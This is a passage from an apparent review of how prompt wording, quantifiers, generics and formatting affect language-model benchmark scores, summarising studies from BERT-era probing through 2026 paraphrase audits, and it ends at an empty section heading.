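Suppose that the list for strawberries consists of "edible", "red" and "wild", and that all strawberries are edible, most are red and a small share are wild. By the logicians' definitions, and with "few" meaning a small share, the completions have these truth values:

| Template | edible | red | wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strawberries are ___ | true | false | false |
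| Most strawberries are ___ | true | true | false |
| Some strawberries are ___ | true | true | true |
| Few strawberries are ___ | false | false | true |
| No strawberries are ___ | false | false | false |

A fixed key gives credit for all three words in every row. After "no", a model scores zero if it completes the sentence truthfully and gets full marks if it ignores the quantifier and writes "red". An evaluator should therefore hope for a lower score with "no" than with "most".

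A low score after "no" doesn't prove that the model understood the word, because an unusual opening could also lower the score. To distinguish these explanations, the evaluator needs a second list, of properties that strawberries lack, such as "blue". If the model understood the word, these should become more likely after "no" as "red" becomes less likely. Even then, people rarely write sentences like "No strawberries are blue". They are more likely to write that no strawberries are left, and "left" is on neither list.

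The gap between "most" and "all" is harder to interpret. Most strawberries are red, but "all strawberries are red" is false because some are unripe. A model that filled in the templates accurately would therefore lose points after "all" on every property with exceptions. This could affect up to half of the answer key in the dataset that Apidianaki and Garí Soler used. If this explains the drop, scores should fall only on that half, and models should do as well on properties like "edible" after "all" as after "most". The speakers' labels would make this easy to check, but neither study reports scores by template for each half.

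Yang and colleagues report separate scores for prototypical and other properties, using each model's chosen template. With "most", BERT-large ranked 39.4% of the prototypical properties in its top ten and 48.1% of the others, although a model guided by "most" might be expected to do better on the prototypical ones. Writers seldom mention what everyone knows, and the frequency of phrases in web text favours the other properties even more strongly (58.8% to 36.5%). Whatever effect "most" had, it did not outweigh this bias.

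BERT's own completions suggest another reason for the drop. For "all balloons are ___", Apidianaki and Garí Soler list "empty", "free", "flown", "filled", "lit", "inflated", "green", "destroyed", "closed" and "used". Most of these describe the state of particular balloons at a particular time, as in a report or a set of instructions, whereas the answer key contains what people consider important about balloons in general. "All" may therefore lower the score by shifting BERT's predictions toward words used in that kind of text, without any sensitivity to exceptions.

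A reversed version of the test also casts doubt on whether BERT's predictions took exceptions into account. Apidianaki and Garí Soler gave BERT the property and hid the quantifier, as in "___ bananas are healthy". If BERT associated "all" with properties that have no exceptions, it should have ranked "all" higher for the prototypical half. The mean reciprocal rank of "all" in BERT-large was 0.220 for that half and 0.221 for the other. When "all" and "some" were both among the ten most likely words, BERT-large ranked "all" above "some" in 55% of the sentences about prototypical properties and in 67% of the others, where "some" was the expected answer. Its top prediction was usually "the". Apidianaki and Garí Soler concluded that BERT's predictions mostly reflect how common such words are in general. This result covers only BERT, so GPT-2's small drop after "all" could have a different cause.

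The key is also incomplete, which can lower the score with any quantifier. Two linguistics postgraduates judged the ten guesses BERT-large made for each of 90 nouns with the "most" template. One accepted 426 of the 900 guesses, the other accepted 291, and both accepted 224. Only 89 matched the fixed key. For a bomb, for example, "deadly" counts as wrong because the key lists "lethal" instead. If a new quantifier makes a model switch from a listed word to an equally good unlisted one, the score falls.

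### Generics and their exceptions

Without a quantifier, the template becomes a generic, like "strawberries are red". Generics don't specify how many members of the group have the property, and people accept many that don't hold for all members, or even for most. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true, although only mature females do. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an opposite example, "Canadians are right-handed", which is true of most Canadians but false as a generic.

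So prevalence, the share of the group that has the property, can't be all that matters. Ryu and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate 64 generics that describe a feature. They found that acceptance also depends on cue validity, which is how strongly the property indicates that something belongs to the group. They fitted this formula:

```
A = −1.81 + 0.04·P + 1.16·C − 0.01·P·C
```

*A* is acceptance and *C* is cue validity, both on scales from −3 to 3, and *P* is prevalence from 0 to 100. If 10% of a group has a property with a cue validity of 2, the formula gives an acceptance of 0.71, so people would tend to accept the generic, as they accept "mosquitoes carry malaria". If the cue validity is −1, the formula gives −2.47, a clear rejection. Raising prevalence to 90% adds 1.6 points in the first case and 4.0 in the second, so prevalence matters less when the property is distinctive.

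Recent models judge generics in a similar way. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, put the same questions to twelve models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash. Prevalence and cue validity both affected the models' judgments, and generally combined as they do in people's judgments, though less clearly. Whether the models judged the statement to be factually true mattered most.

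There is therefore no fixed share of a group that must have a property for a generic to be acceptable, and no single quantified template is the natural equivalent of "strawberries are ___". Three other studies tried to find out which quantifier models treat as the default.

### BERT-type models and "all"

People sometimes accept "all ducks lay eggs" because they accept "ducks lay eggs". Psychologists call this generic overgeneralization. Ralethe and Buys (2022), in *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for it in BERT and RoBERTa, using generics about 448 kinds of animal. Of these generics, 5,884 describe a property that a minority of the animals have ("lions have manes"), and 8,750 describe one that a majority have ("tigers have stripes").

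They put a gap before each generic and measured how highly BERT and RoBERTa ranked six quantifiers as fillers: "all", "every", "most", "some", "few" and "many". For "___ lions have manes", BERT's top five predictions were "all", "most", "some", "every" and "many", while RoBERTa's top prediction was "some". The quantifiers' mean reciprocal rank in BERT was 0.326 for minority generics and 0.337 for majority generics. In RoBERTa, it was 0.329 for minority generics and 0.428 for majority generics.

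Ralethe and Buys's measure counts "some" as an error just like "all", although "some lions have manes" is true. High ranks therefore show only that the models rank quantifiers highly at the start of such sentences, which doesn't support Ralethe and Buys's interpretation that the models overgeneralize. BERT's prediction about lions fits overgeneralization, as does the preference for "all" that Apidianaki and Garí Soler found, but "all" is also a more common word than "some" or "most".

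In a second test, Ralethe and Buys trained the models to separate generics from statements about individuals, such as "a pitbull mauled a child". They then added quantifiers that made the generics false, as in "most lions have manes" and "few tigers have stripes". BERT classified only 8% to 10% of these as non-generic, and RoBERTa 6% to 8%. This is weak evidence too, since the models had not been trained to judge whether a sentence was true.

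Their last test is more useful for interpreting fixed-key scores, and it includes "few". They removed the final word of each generic, put a quantifier in front and measured the rank of the missing word. "Manes" should rank higher after "few lions have" than after "most lions have", while "stripes" should rank higher after "most tigers have". The scores are mean reciprocal ranks:

| Missing word | Model | Few | Some | Many | Most |
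|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True of a minority | BERT | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| True of a minority | RoBERTa | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| True of a majority | BERT | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| True of a majority | RoBERTa | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Changing "most" to "few" raised the rank of minority properties and lowered that of majority properties. A general drop in scores after "few" could not explain both changes. Pooling the two groups in proportion to their size would hide most of this, giving BERT 0.62 after "most" and 0.54 after "few". That difference combines a rise of 0.13 for minority properties with a fall of 0.23 for majority properties. Both changes are in the right direction, but the pooled scores alone would suggest a mild weakness with "few".

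Ralethe and Buys ran this test only on versions of the models that they had trained further on some 400,000 facts about animals, so it doesn't show what ordinary BERT would do. They also sorted the generics partly by the quantifiers the sentences originally contained, which they then deleted. So a model that had learned which words tend to follow "few" and "most" in web text might produce the same pattern without using any information about how many lions have manes. Even the further-trained BERT ranked "manes" second for "most lions have ___".

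### GPT-type models: "some", "most" or "all"

Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi (2024), in *Quantifying Generalizations*, collected 1,837 sentences and paired each with the quantifier people would choose. The sentences range from "unicycles clean dishes" ("no") to "whales are mammals" ("all"), and those for "most" and "few" include the sentences Michaelov and Bergen used. Collacciani and colleagues put each of the five quantifiers in front of every sentence and measured the average surprisal per word piece in BERT-large, GPT-2 XL, Llama-2 and Mistral.

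Sentences with the quantifier people chose should have had the lowest surprisal, but people's choice had little effect. The models mostly gave lower surprisal to sentences with "some", "most" and "all", whatever the sentence was about. Collacciani and colleagues suspect that such a general preference also explains Gupta's scores of around 50%, but he measured surprisal only on the last word, so his scores did not include the quantifier's own surprisal.

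They then asked the chat versions of Llama-2 and Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters, to pick the "most truthful" of the five versions. The table shows how often each model agreed with people:

| People's choice | Llama-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| No | 27.8% | 69.0% |
| Few | 9.2% | 0% |
| Some | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Most | 19.8% | 0% |
| All | 0% | 15.8% |

Both models chose "some" far too often, which explains their high scores in that row. For true generics, however, "some" is defensible, because "some whales are mammals" is true by the logicians' definition and a person asked for the most truthful sentence might well pick the most cautious true one. This reasoning doesn't apply to sentences like "unicycles clean dishes", where Llama-2 chose "no" only 27.8% of the time.

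The default changed with the question. When Collacciani and colleagues first stated the generic ("Birds fly, therefore...") and asked for the correct continuation, both models moved towards "most" and "all", though Mistral still overused "some". Similarly, people who are told that an unfamiliar group has a trait, such as "morseths have silver fur", assume that nearly all its members have it. Collacciani and colleagues used only one wording for each question, so another wording might have produced a different default.

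Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, avoided questions and went back to surprisal, but measured it only on the property. For "tigers have stripes", they compared the surprisal of "stripes" after "all tigers have", "most tigers have" and "some tigers have". The quantifier with the lowest value counts as the best fit:

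```
best q = the quantifier q that minimises  −(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | q, preceding words)
```

Here t₁ … tₙ are the tokens of the property. The words before the property don't enter the sum, so it doesn't matter how common the quantifier is. This seems to explain much of the earlier null result. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues took sentences that originally had no quantifier and checked how often each measure selected that option from four. Without context, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 34% when they measured only the property and 0.7% when they measured the whole sentence.

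Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues applied the method to 970 generics from web pages and Reddit, using three Mistral models of different sizes. Given a choice of "all", "most" and "some", "all" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40% of the generics, and "some" for about 18%. For example, "all" best fitted "omnivores eat both plants and animals", and "some" best fitted "berries are toxic to humans but loved by birds". The researchers take the 18% as an estimate of how many generics describe only a minority, but some of those generics look misclassified. For instance, Mistral-7B matched "some" with "modern day birds descend from dinosaurs", which is true of all birds.

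These GPT-type models have no single default quantifier for generics. The chat models favoured "some" when asked to choose a sentence and stronger quantifiers when a generic came first, while the Mistral models split most of their probability between "all" and "most". The newer models that Padmanabhan and colleagues tested placed generics between "some" and "all".

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues' method applies the fixed-key test to one property at a time, so the even split matters for fixed answer keys. If some properties are most likely with "all" and about as many others are most likely with "most", replacing one quantifier with the other will make some answers more likely and others less likely. The average may barely change, as with GPT-2 in Yang and colleagues' table, even if the quantifier strongly affects many of the nouns.

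## Comparing hand-written prompts for the same task

Changing a quantifier can change what a prompt means, so a model may be right to answer differently. Scores are easier to interpret when every prompt asks for the same thing in different words. Several research groups compared sets of such prompts between 2019 and 2023. People wrote at least some of the prompts in each set, and in some studies software added paraphrases. The numbers below come from models that are now obsolete, ranging from BERT to GPT-3.5.

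### One-word edits to factual templates

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested BERT on LAMA, a benchmark of facts with one hand-written cloze template for each of 41 relations. The template for an athlete's position is "x plays in y position". The evaluator replaces *x* with a name, and BERT fills in *y*. Jiang and colleagues found alternative templates by searching Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the *x* and the *y* of a known fact, and by translating existing templates into German and back.

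The table shows some of the changes that helped most, in percentage points of accuracy. The first three replace a single word.

| Relation | First template | Second template | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing position | x plays in y position | x plays at y position | 23.2 |
| Country of origin | x was created in y | x was made in y | 10.8 |
| Country of origin | x was created in y | x is created in y | 10.0 |
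| Subclass | x is a subclass of y | x is a type of y | 22.7 |
| Record label | x is represented by music label y | x recorded for y | 17.2 |
| Religion | x is affiliated with the y religion | x who converted to y | 60.0 |

Jiang and colleagues list only edits that raised accuracy, but reversing any of them would lower it by the same amount. Changing "plays at" to "plays in", for example, would lower accuracy by 23.2 points. The listed edits are also selected examples. When they picked the best template for each relation on separate training facts, average accuracy rose from 31.1% to 34.1% for the smaller BERT and from 32.3% to 39.4% for the larger one.

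Part of that gain may come from templates that favour common answers. French is the right answer for more than half of the native-language facts, and a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0% overall. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated a second score that gives every distinct answer equal weight. On that measure, the best single alternatives did not raise the smaller BERT's score above the 22.8% it got with the hand-written templates. The larger BERT still improved, from 25.7% to 28.1%. The biggest gain in the table may have the same cause, because "who converted to" probably makes a few major religions likely whatever name comes before it. That wording also changes the meaning, since most people who belong to a religion never converted to it.

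Jiang and colleagues argue that a score from one template is only a lower bound on what a model knows. If a fact counts as known whenever any template retrieves it, the smaller BERT scores up to 52.6%. That figure overestimates what the model knows, since dozens of templates give it many chances to guess a common answer by luck. But BERT could clearly produce many facts that the hand-written template failed to retrieve.

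### Choosing a prompt with extra labelled data

Jiang and colleagues used about 950 training facts per relation to choose among templates. This is reasonable for finding out what a model knows, but it is a problem for few-shot scores, which should measure what a model can do with, say, five solved examples. If a researcher tries twelve wordings on 1,000 labelled questions and keeps the best, the score depends on 1,005 labelled examples, although only five appear in the prompt, and someone who had only those five could not have chosen the wording this way.

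In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how much the choice of wording matters. They took the LAMA relations and removed facts that are easy to guess from the name alone. For each relation, they used an average of 12 wordings, made up of the hand-written templates and a selection of those from Jiang and colleagues. They tested nine models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, with five solved examples in each prompt.

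Perez and colleagues mainly used cross-validation to choose a wording without extra data. The evaluator puts four of the five examples in the prompt and records the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth. The evaluator repeats this with each example left out in turn and the other four in every order, then does the same for each wording and keeps the one that makes the correct answers most likely. They also tried a variant that predicts each answer from only the examples before it.

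Neither method worked well. The wordings they chose scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones on average, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. These figures imply that an average wording scored very roughly 6 to 12 points below the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. For models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, the wording cross-validation chose beat the average wording only about 56% of the time. Using as many as 40 examples didn't reliably help.

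Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated few-shot ability, including the GPT-3 paper, where Brown and colleagues had tried different phrasings on labelled development data. The size of the overestimate is less certain, because the "best" wording in their comparison is the one with the highest test accuracy. Some of its lead must be luck. Suppose twelve wordings are equally good, with a true accuracy *p*, and the evaluator scores each on its own set of *n* questions. The highest of the twelve scores will exceed *p* by about

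```
1.63 × √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

With p = 0.5 and n = 120, the number of test questions Perez and colleagues used per relation, this comes to 7.4 points. With 1,000 questions it would be 2.6 points. The real figure is smaller, because all the wordings were tested on the same questions and their scores tend to rise and fall together. Still, chance could account for a good part of the 5 to 7 points.

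For three other tasks, Perez and colleagues used three or four hand-written prompts each rather than machine-made ones. On CommitmentBank, where the model decides whether one text implies or contradicts another, choosing the prompt by cross-validation had a 20% chance of lowering the largest GPT-3's accuracy by about 15% compared with an average prompt. So even choosing well among three prompts was hard with only a few examples.

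### Whether models favour the same prompts

EleutherAI tested whether some prompt wordings work better for every model, which would let an evaluator find a good one once and reuse it. The task was SST, in which the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Adam Shimi, who suggested the experiment, wrote a range of few-shot prompts, hoping that larger models would cope with more kinds of wording. The GPT-2 models did too badly to be useful, which left three of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models (Ada, Babbage and Curie) and two sizes of GPT-Neo.

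| Model | Mean accuracy over prompts | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 51.9% | 3.7 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 69.4% | 8.4 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 67.4% | 8.1 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 63.0% | 5.2 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 56.5% | 6.8 |

Larger models' scores were no more consistent across prompts. Babbage did slightly better than the larger Curie, and the smaller GPT-Neo beat the larger one. Scores generally varied more in the models that did better. Surprisingly, there was almost no correlation between models in which prompts worked best, even though the models had learned from similar text.

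This is partly expected for Ada, because its mean is close to the 50% that guessing gives. Its ranking of the prompts may therefore be mostly noise, which wouldn't be expected to correlate with anything. That doesn't explain the result for Babbage and Curie, whose scores were well above chance and varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

Prompts for factual questions transferred better between models. Perez and colleagues found that the wording with the highest test accuracy for one model also did reasonably well on models of similar size. Jiang and colleagues combined several templates with a weight for each and found that weights fitted to the larger BERT worked about as well on the smaller BERT as weights fitted to the smaller one. This is possibly because factual templates differ more in substance. "Is a type of" may be a clearer way to ask any model about subclasses, whereas two polite requests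 to classify a film review differ only in style.

### Changing the grammar of an instruction

*The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) uses 550 hand-written prompts, arranged in parallel groups so that one grammatical feature changes at a time. "Do you find this movie review positive?" is an active question in the present tense. Its counterparts include the statement "You find this movie review positive", the order "Tell me if you find this movie review positive", the passive "Is this movie review found positive?", and versions in the past and future tenses. Other versions begin with a modal verb such as "could", "might" or "must", or replace "review" with a synonym such as "appraisal" or "critique".

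Leidinger and colleagues tested five models: LLaMA with 30 billion parameters, OPT with 1.3 and 30 billion, and OPT-IML in the same two sizes. OPT-IML is OPT with further training on written instructions. The six datasets covered three tasks:

- sentiment: SST and IMDB, a collection of much longer film reviews
- inference between texts: CommitmentBank and RTE, where the model decides whether one text follows from another
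- question answering: BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and ARC-Easy, the easier half of the science benchmark ARC

All the prompts were zero-shot, because solved examples would have added another source of variation. Each ended with a line such as "Choices: yes or no? Answer:", and the permitted answer with the highest log-likelihood counted as the model's choice. Each score for a single prompt is based on 500 items.

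The table gives the lowest and highest average accuracy on SST within each grammatical category. Each average covers several prompts.

| What varies | LLaMA 30B | OPT 30B | OPT-IML 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 82.5 (statement) to 83.7 (order) | 76.2 (statement) to 79.9 (question) | 91.1 (statement) to 92.7 (order) |
| Voice | 78.3 (passive) to 81.9 (active) | 69.5 (active) to 71.0 (passive) | 92.3 (active) to 92.6 (passive) |
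| Tense | 80.8 (past) to 85.7 (future) | 79.9 (present) to 87.4 (future) | 91.7 (past) to 92.3 (present) |
| Modal verb | 75.5 ("must") to 86.0 ("would") | 66.0 ("might") to 82.9 ("must") | 92.3 ("would") to 92.9 ("might") |
| Synonym | 81.6 ("commentary") to 84.4 ("critique") | 64.3 ("commentary") to 80.8 ("review") | 92.2 ("review") to 93.2 ("appraisal") |

Leidinger and colleagues found that no grammatical choice worked best across models and datasets. "Must", for example, was the worst modal verb for LLaMA and the best for OPT. Active sentences, the present tense and common words did not generally do best either, though the researchers had expected this because such wording is most common in training data. Most of the instructions used to train OPT-IML on film reviews contain the word "review", yet on IMDB the 30-billion-parameter version scored 88.8% with "review" and 92.9% with "appraisal".

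The largest shift that Leidinger and colleagues highlight is 17 points, between prompts using "might" and "must" for OPT 30B, but their results include larger ones. The smaller OPT-IML averaged 92.8% on SST with prompts phrased as questions and 64.3% with statements. It scored 91.6% with "Is this a good movie" but only 35.8% with "This is a good movie".

Some of these differences aren't prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because the edits change what the prompt asks. "Must you find this movie review positive?" is about an obligation, and "May you find this movie review positive" sounds like a wish. A statement followed by "yes or no?" doesn't clearly ask for anything. Most people would still guess the intended task from the closing line, but changes of synonym or tense are better evidence of prompt sensitivity. With OPT 30B on SST, synonyms changed the average by up to 16 points and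 tenses by up to 7.

Single prompts also differ more than the averages show. OPT 30B scored 89.2% on SST with "Do you find this movie review positive?" and 45.4% with "Does this movie review make people think this is a good movie". On IMDB the order reversed, with scores of 56.6% and 78.6%. The two datasets pose the same task and differ only in the length and style of the reviews, so an evaluator who chose the better question on one would have chosen the worse one for the other. Similarly, the smaller OPT-IML's best prompt on IMDB scored 97.6% there but 51.6% on SST, barely above chance.

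Training on instructions made scores less sensitive to wording in some cases. The larger OPT-IML scored between 91% and 94% in every category on SST, which was part of its training. IMDB was also part of its training, but its average there was 71.3% with statements and 89.9% with questions, and it rose from 89.9% in the present tense to 96.1% in the past. Between the 1.3- and 30-billion-parameter versions, the gap between the best and worst prompts closed only on RTE and widened on IMDB and CommitmentBank. Effects were mostly smaller on the question-answering and inference tasks, often 5 points or less, but several models were close to chance on those tasks, which leaves less room for a bad prompt to lower the score.

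### Whether familiar wording works better

A natural explanation for such differences is that models do best with wording they have often seen. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, tested this idea a year before Leidinger and colleagues and came to the opposite conclusion. Both studies measured familiarity by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

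```
perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )
```

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Wording that resembles the training text has low perplexity.

Gonen and colleagues wrote or collected 4 to 13 prompts per task and used machine paraphrases to expand each set to between 94 and 178. They tested three sizes of OPT and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, with no solved examples in the prompts. On AG News, where the model sorts news articles by topic, the largest OPT scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all AG News prompts, the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.81, so prompts with lower perplexity tended to score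 higher.

AG News was their clearest case. The next table counts the rank correlations between perplexity and accuracy in both studies, one for each pair of model and classification dataset. Correlations with a p-value below 0.05 count as significant.

| Study | Pairs | Lower perplexity significantly better | Higher perplexity significantly better | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonen and colleagues | 28 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
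| Leidinger and colleagues | 30 | 6 | 9 | 15 |

The two studies disagree, but each one's general conclusion is stronger than its results support. Gonen and colleagues found the expected relation in half of their pairs, and Leidinger and colleagues found no consistent direction. Three of the four exceptions in the first study are the three OPT models on IMDB, the only dataset that both studies used. For OPT 30B on IMDB, Gonen and colleagues report a correlation of +0.22 and Leidinger and colleagues report −0.37, so each result contradicts its own study's general conclusion. The difference must come mainly from the prompts, which suggests that the correlation depends heavily on which prompts a researcher compares.

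Perplexity may also be a poor measure on IMDB. Both studies averaged it over the whole prompt, including the item, and IMDB reviews are long, so the instruction makes up only a small share of the tokens. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares two prompts that differ in a few words and calculates how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those words. The same calculation could show whether the instruction or the review accounts for the results on IMDB.

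Gonen and colleagues have better evidence from tasks where the model supplies a word. When the prompt asked for a translation, as in 'The word for "dog" in French is', lower perplexity was associated with a higher probability for the correct word in all nine languages they tried with OPT. Punctuation explains part of this correlation. Prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and worked better, perhaps because an opening quotation mark signals that a single word comes next. Among the prompts with quotation marks, the correlation was weaker but still negative, at −0.28 to −0.38.

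Choosing prompts by low perplexity brought small and uneven gains. The three prompts with the lowest perplexity beat the average hand-written prompt by 1.8 points for the largest OPT and 2.3 points for BLOOM. BLOOM's results ranged from a gain of 10.0 points on one news dataset to a loss of 12.5 on AG News, even though perplexity and accuracy were correlated there. The method needs no labelled examples, which is an advantage over the approaches that Perez and colleagues criticised, but it can't guarantee a better prompt on any particular task.

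Word frequency predicted accuracy even less well. Leidinger and colleagues counted how often each synonym occurs in a 14-billion-word collection of web text. Of 30 correlations between frequency and accuracy, only four were significant, and in three of those, rarer words were associated with higher accuracy. Neither prompt length nor the number of dictionary senses of a word was consistently related to accuracy.

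Gonen and colleagues' data also suggest that models share some good prompts. The largest OPT and BLOOM models had an average of 7.1 of their 10 lowest-perplexity prompts in common, but only 3.1 of their 10 most accurate. Two random choices of ten from sets of this size would share about 0.8, so the overlap in accurate prompts was still better than chance. EleutherAI's finding of "almost no correlation" on SST therefore seems too strong as a general rule.

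### Instructions for the wrong task

If the meaning of an instruction guides a model, a wrong instruction should do more damage than an unusual synonym. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on RTE. They wrote over 30 templates, which place different text around the two passages:

| Kind of template | Example of the added text |
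|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that "..."? |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as: "..."? |
| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | None, only the two passages |

Webson and Pavlick gave the largest GPT-3 model 16 solved examples in the prompt. Its accuracy was practically the same with instructive, misleading and irrelevant templates, and clearly worse only with null templates, where it scored below 50%. Smaller models, including T0, which its developers had trained on hundreds of hand-written prompts, learned as quickly with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. For these models, "few-shot" means that Webson and Pavlick used the examples to update the model's parameters instead of placing them in the prompt.

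Solved examples can reveal the task by themselves, so these results don't prove that a model would ignore an instruction if it had no examples. The zero-shot tests are better evidence, though only T0 and its variants scored far enough above chance for a useful comparison. T0++, the version with the most training tasks, did best on average with proper instructions and significantly worse with every other kind. Yet it scored 78% when the template asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with "Are we justified in saying...?" All the RTE passages are grammatical, so a model that followed the first template would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when the instruction was replaced with a complaint about Middle English inflections.

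The answer words mattered more than the template. After training on 32 examples, ALBERT, a small BERT-type model, had a median accuracy 22.2 points higher when "yes" and "no" had their usual meanings than when they were swapped. Models also learned faster with "yes" and "no" than with similar pairs such as "agree" and "disagree". An irrelevant template with sensible answer words often beat a proper instruction that used "cat" and "dog" as the answers.

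In the grammatical tests, OPT lost 17 points when "must" became "might", probably because the new word shifted the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for reasons unrelated to the request. A model that handles a question about grammar and a question about inference in the same way is unlikely to be reacting to fine differences between obligation and possibility. Leidinger and colleagues' control without any instruction also fits this explanation, since LLaMA scored 83.2% on SST with only the review and the answer choices, about the same as its average of 83.4% with questions.

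Webson and Pavlick considered whether models ignore the instruction. They rejected this explanation because misleading and null templates lowered scores in many comparisons. The added text affected the models, but often not in the way its meaning would affect a person.

### Formatting as a yardstick

Formatting changes leave every word in place, so their effect on scores gives a reference point for judging the effect of wording. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only spaces, punctuation, line breaks, capital letters and the style of numbering. They tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with one or five solved examples, keeping the examples and their order fixed. For each task they sampled ten formats and measured the spread, the difference between the best and worst score.

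The median spread was 7.5 points across LLaMA-2 and Falcon models and numbers of examples, and some tasks had spreads above 70. A few of the single changes were remarkable:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Removing the space after a double colon | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |

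Sclar and colleagues found that most single changes to a prompt moved accuracy by less than 5 points. The share that moved it by 5 points or more was 11% when they took the likeliest permitted answer as the model's choice, and 24% when they checked the text the model wrote.

GPT-3.5, the only model in the study without public weights, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats. LLaMA-2 70B had a median spread of 17.1 points across the same number of formats. Format still affected scores with larger models, extra examples or instruction training. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, and changing the format sometimes reversed which of two models scored higher.

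The gap between the best and worst prompts grows with the number of prompts, so comparing these spreads with the effects of wording takes some care. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected spread over ten prompts is about three times the standard deviation. EleutherAI's standard deviations of 3.7 to 8.4 points would therefore correspond to spreads of about 11 to 26 points. These are larger than the median spread for formatting, but they come from one task and from weak models. The 17-point difference between "must" and "might" is also above that median, but well below the differences that punctuation changes caused on some tasks.

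A researcher who compares two phrasings therefore has to keep the formatting identical, or a stray colon could account for the whole difference in scores. Even with fixed formatting, a single comparison of two prompts gives little evidence about the cause. The studies by Leidinger and colleagues and by Webson and Pavlick are more informative because they average over several prompts of each kind.

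### Later tests

Some later studies retested earlier claims. Perez and colleagues tried the BERT-era templates on GPT-3 and still found large differences between their scores. Leidinger and colleagues tested the earlier claim about perplexity on LLaMA and on instruction-tuned models. All of this work used models from 2023 or earlier.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested changes to the answer options instead of the instruction, using five solved examples and models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 12% for the smallest model and 13% for the other two, and on HellaSwag by 6% to 10%. The paper reports that frontier models are also sensitive to phrasing.

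A model that chose by meaning alone should still find the correct option after the wrong ones are reworded, since they remain wrong. The wrong options' original style may have made them easy to reject. The new wording could also make them more natural, and under log-likelihood scoring a more natural option can score highest even if the model's knowledge of the subject is unchanged.

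## Rewording prompts and questions by machine

A language model can write rewordings faster than people can, and can produce hundreds of thousands of them, enough to cover every question in a benchmark as well as the instruction that introduces it. Nobody reads most of these rewordings, so the results depend on automatic checks that the meaning hasn't changed.

### Making and checking a set of paraphrases

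Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used a procedure with five steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewords each question several times. Each request includes a tip, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or casual.
2. A program counts the words that a rewording shares with the original and divides by the length of the shorter text. It discards the rewording if the result is 0.8 or more.
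3. GPT-4.1-mini answers yes or no to whether the two questions are interchangeable.
4. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, checks that each question follows from the other.
5. Five people judge a sample of about 1,250 pairs.

The overlap filter removes rewordings that barely differ from the original. If the original question is "Which material makes up most of Earth's core?", the filter removes "Which material makes up most of the Earth's core?" because it keeps all eight original words and only adds "the". It keeps "What does Earth's core mainly consist of?", which shares three of its seven words with the original.

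The two-way check, which tests whether each question follows from the other, catches details lost in rewording. Suppose "Which Polish-born physicist won two Nobel Prizes?" becomes "Which physicist won two Nobel Prizes?" The new question follows from the original, but not the other way round. Without "Polish-born", John Bardeen, an American who also won two, is as correct an answer as Marie Curie.

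In the audit, people agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 96.9% from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 94.6% from MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and 92.4% from GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). Agreement on individual pairs was high, but many sets could still contain a faulty rewording. GSM8K questions had an average of 8.4 rewordings each. If 7.6% of rewordings are faulty and the faults are independent, about 49% of sets would contain at least one (1 − 0.924^8.4). The true share is probably lower, because faults are likely to cluster on questions that are hard to reword.

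### Which grammatical changes matter

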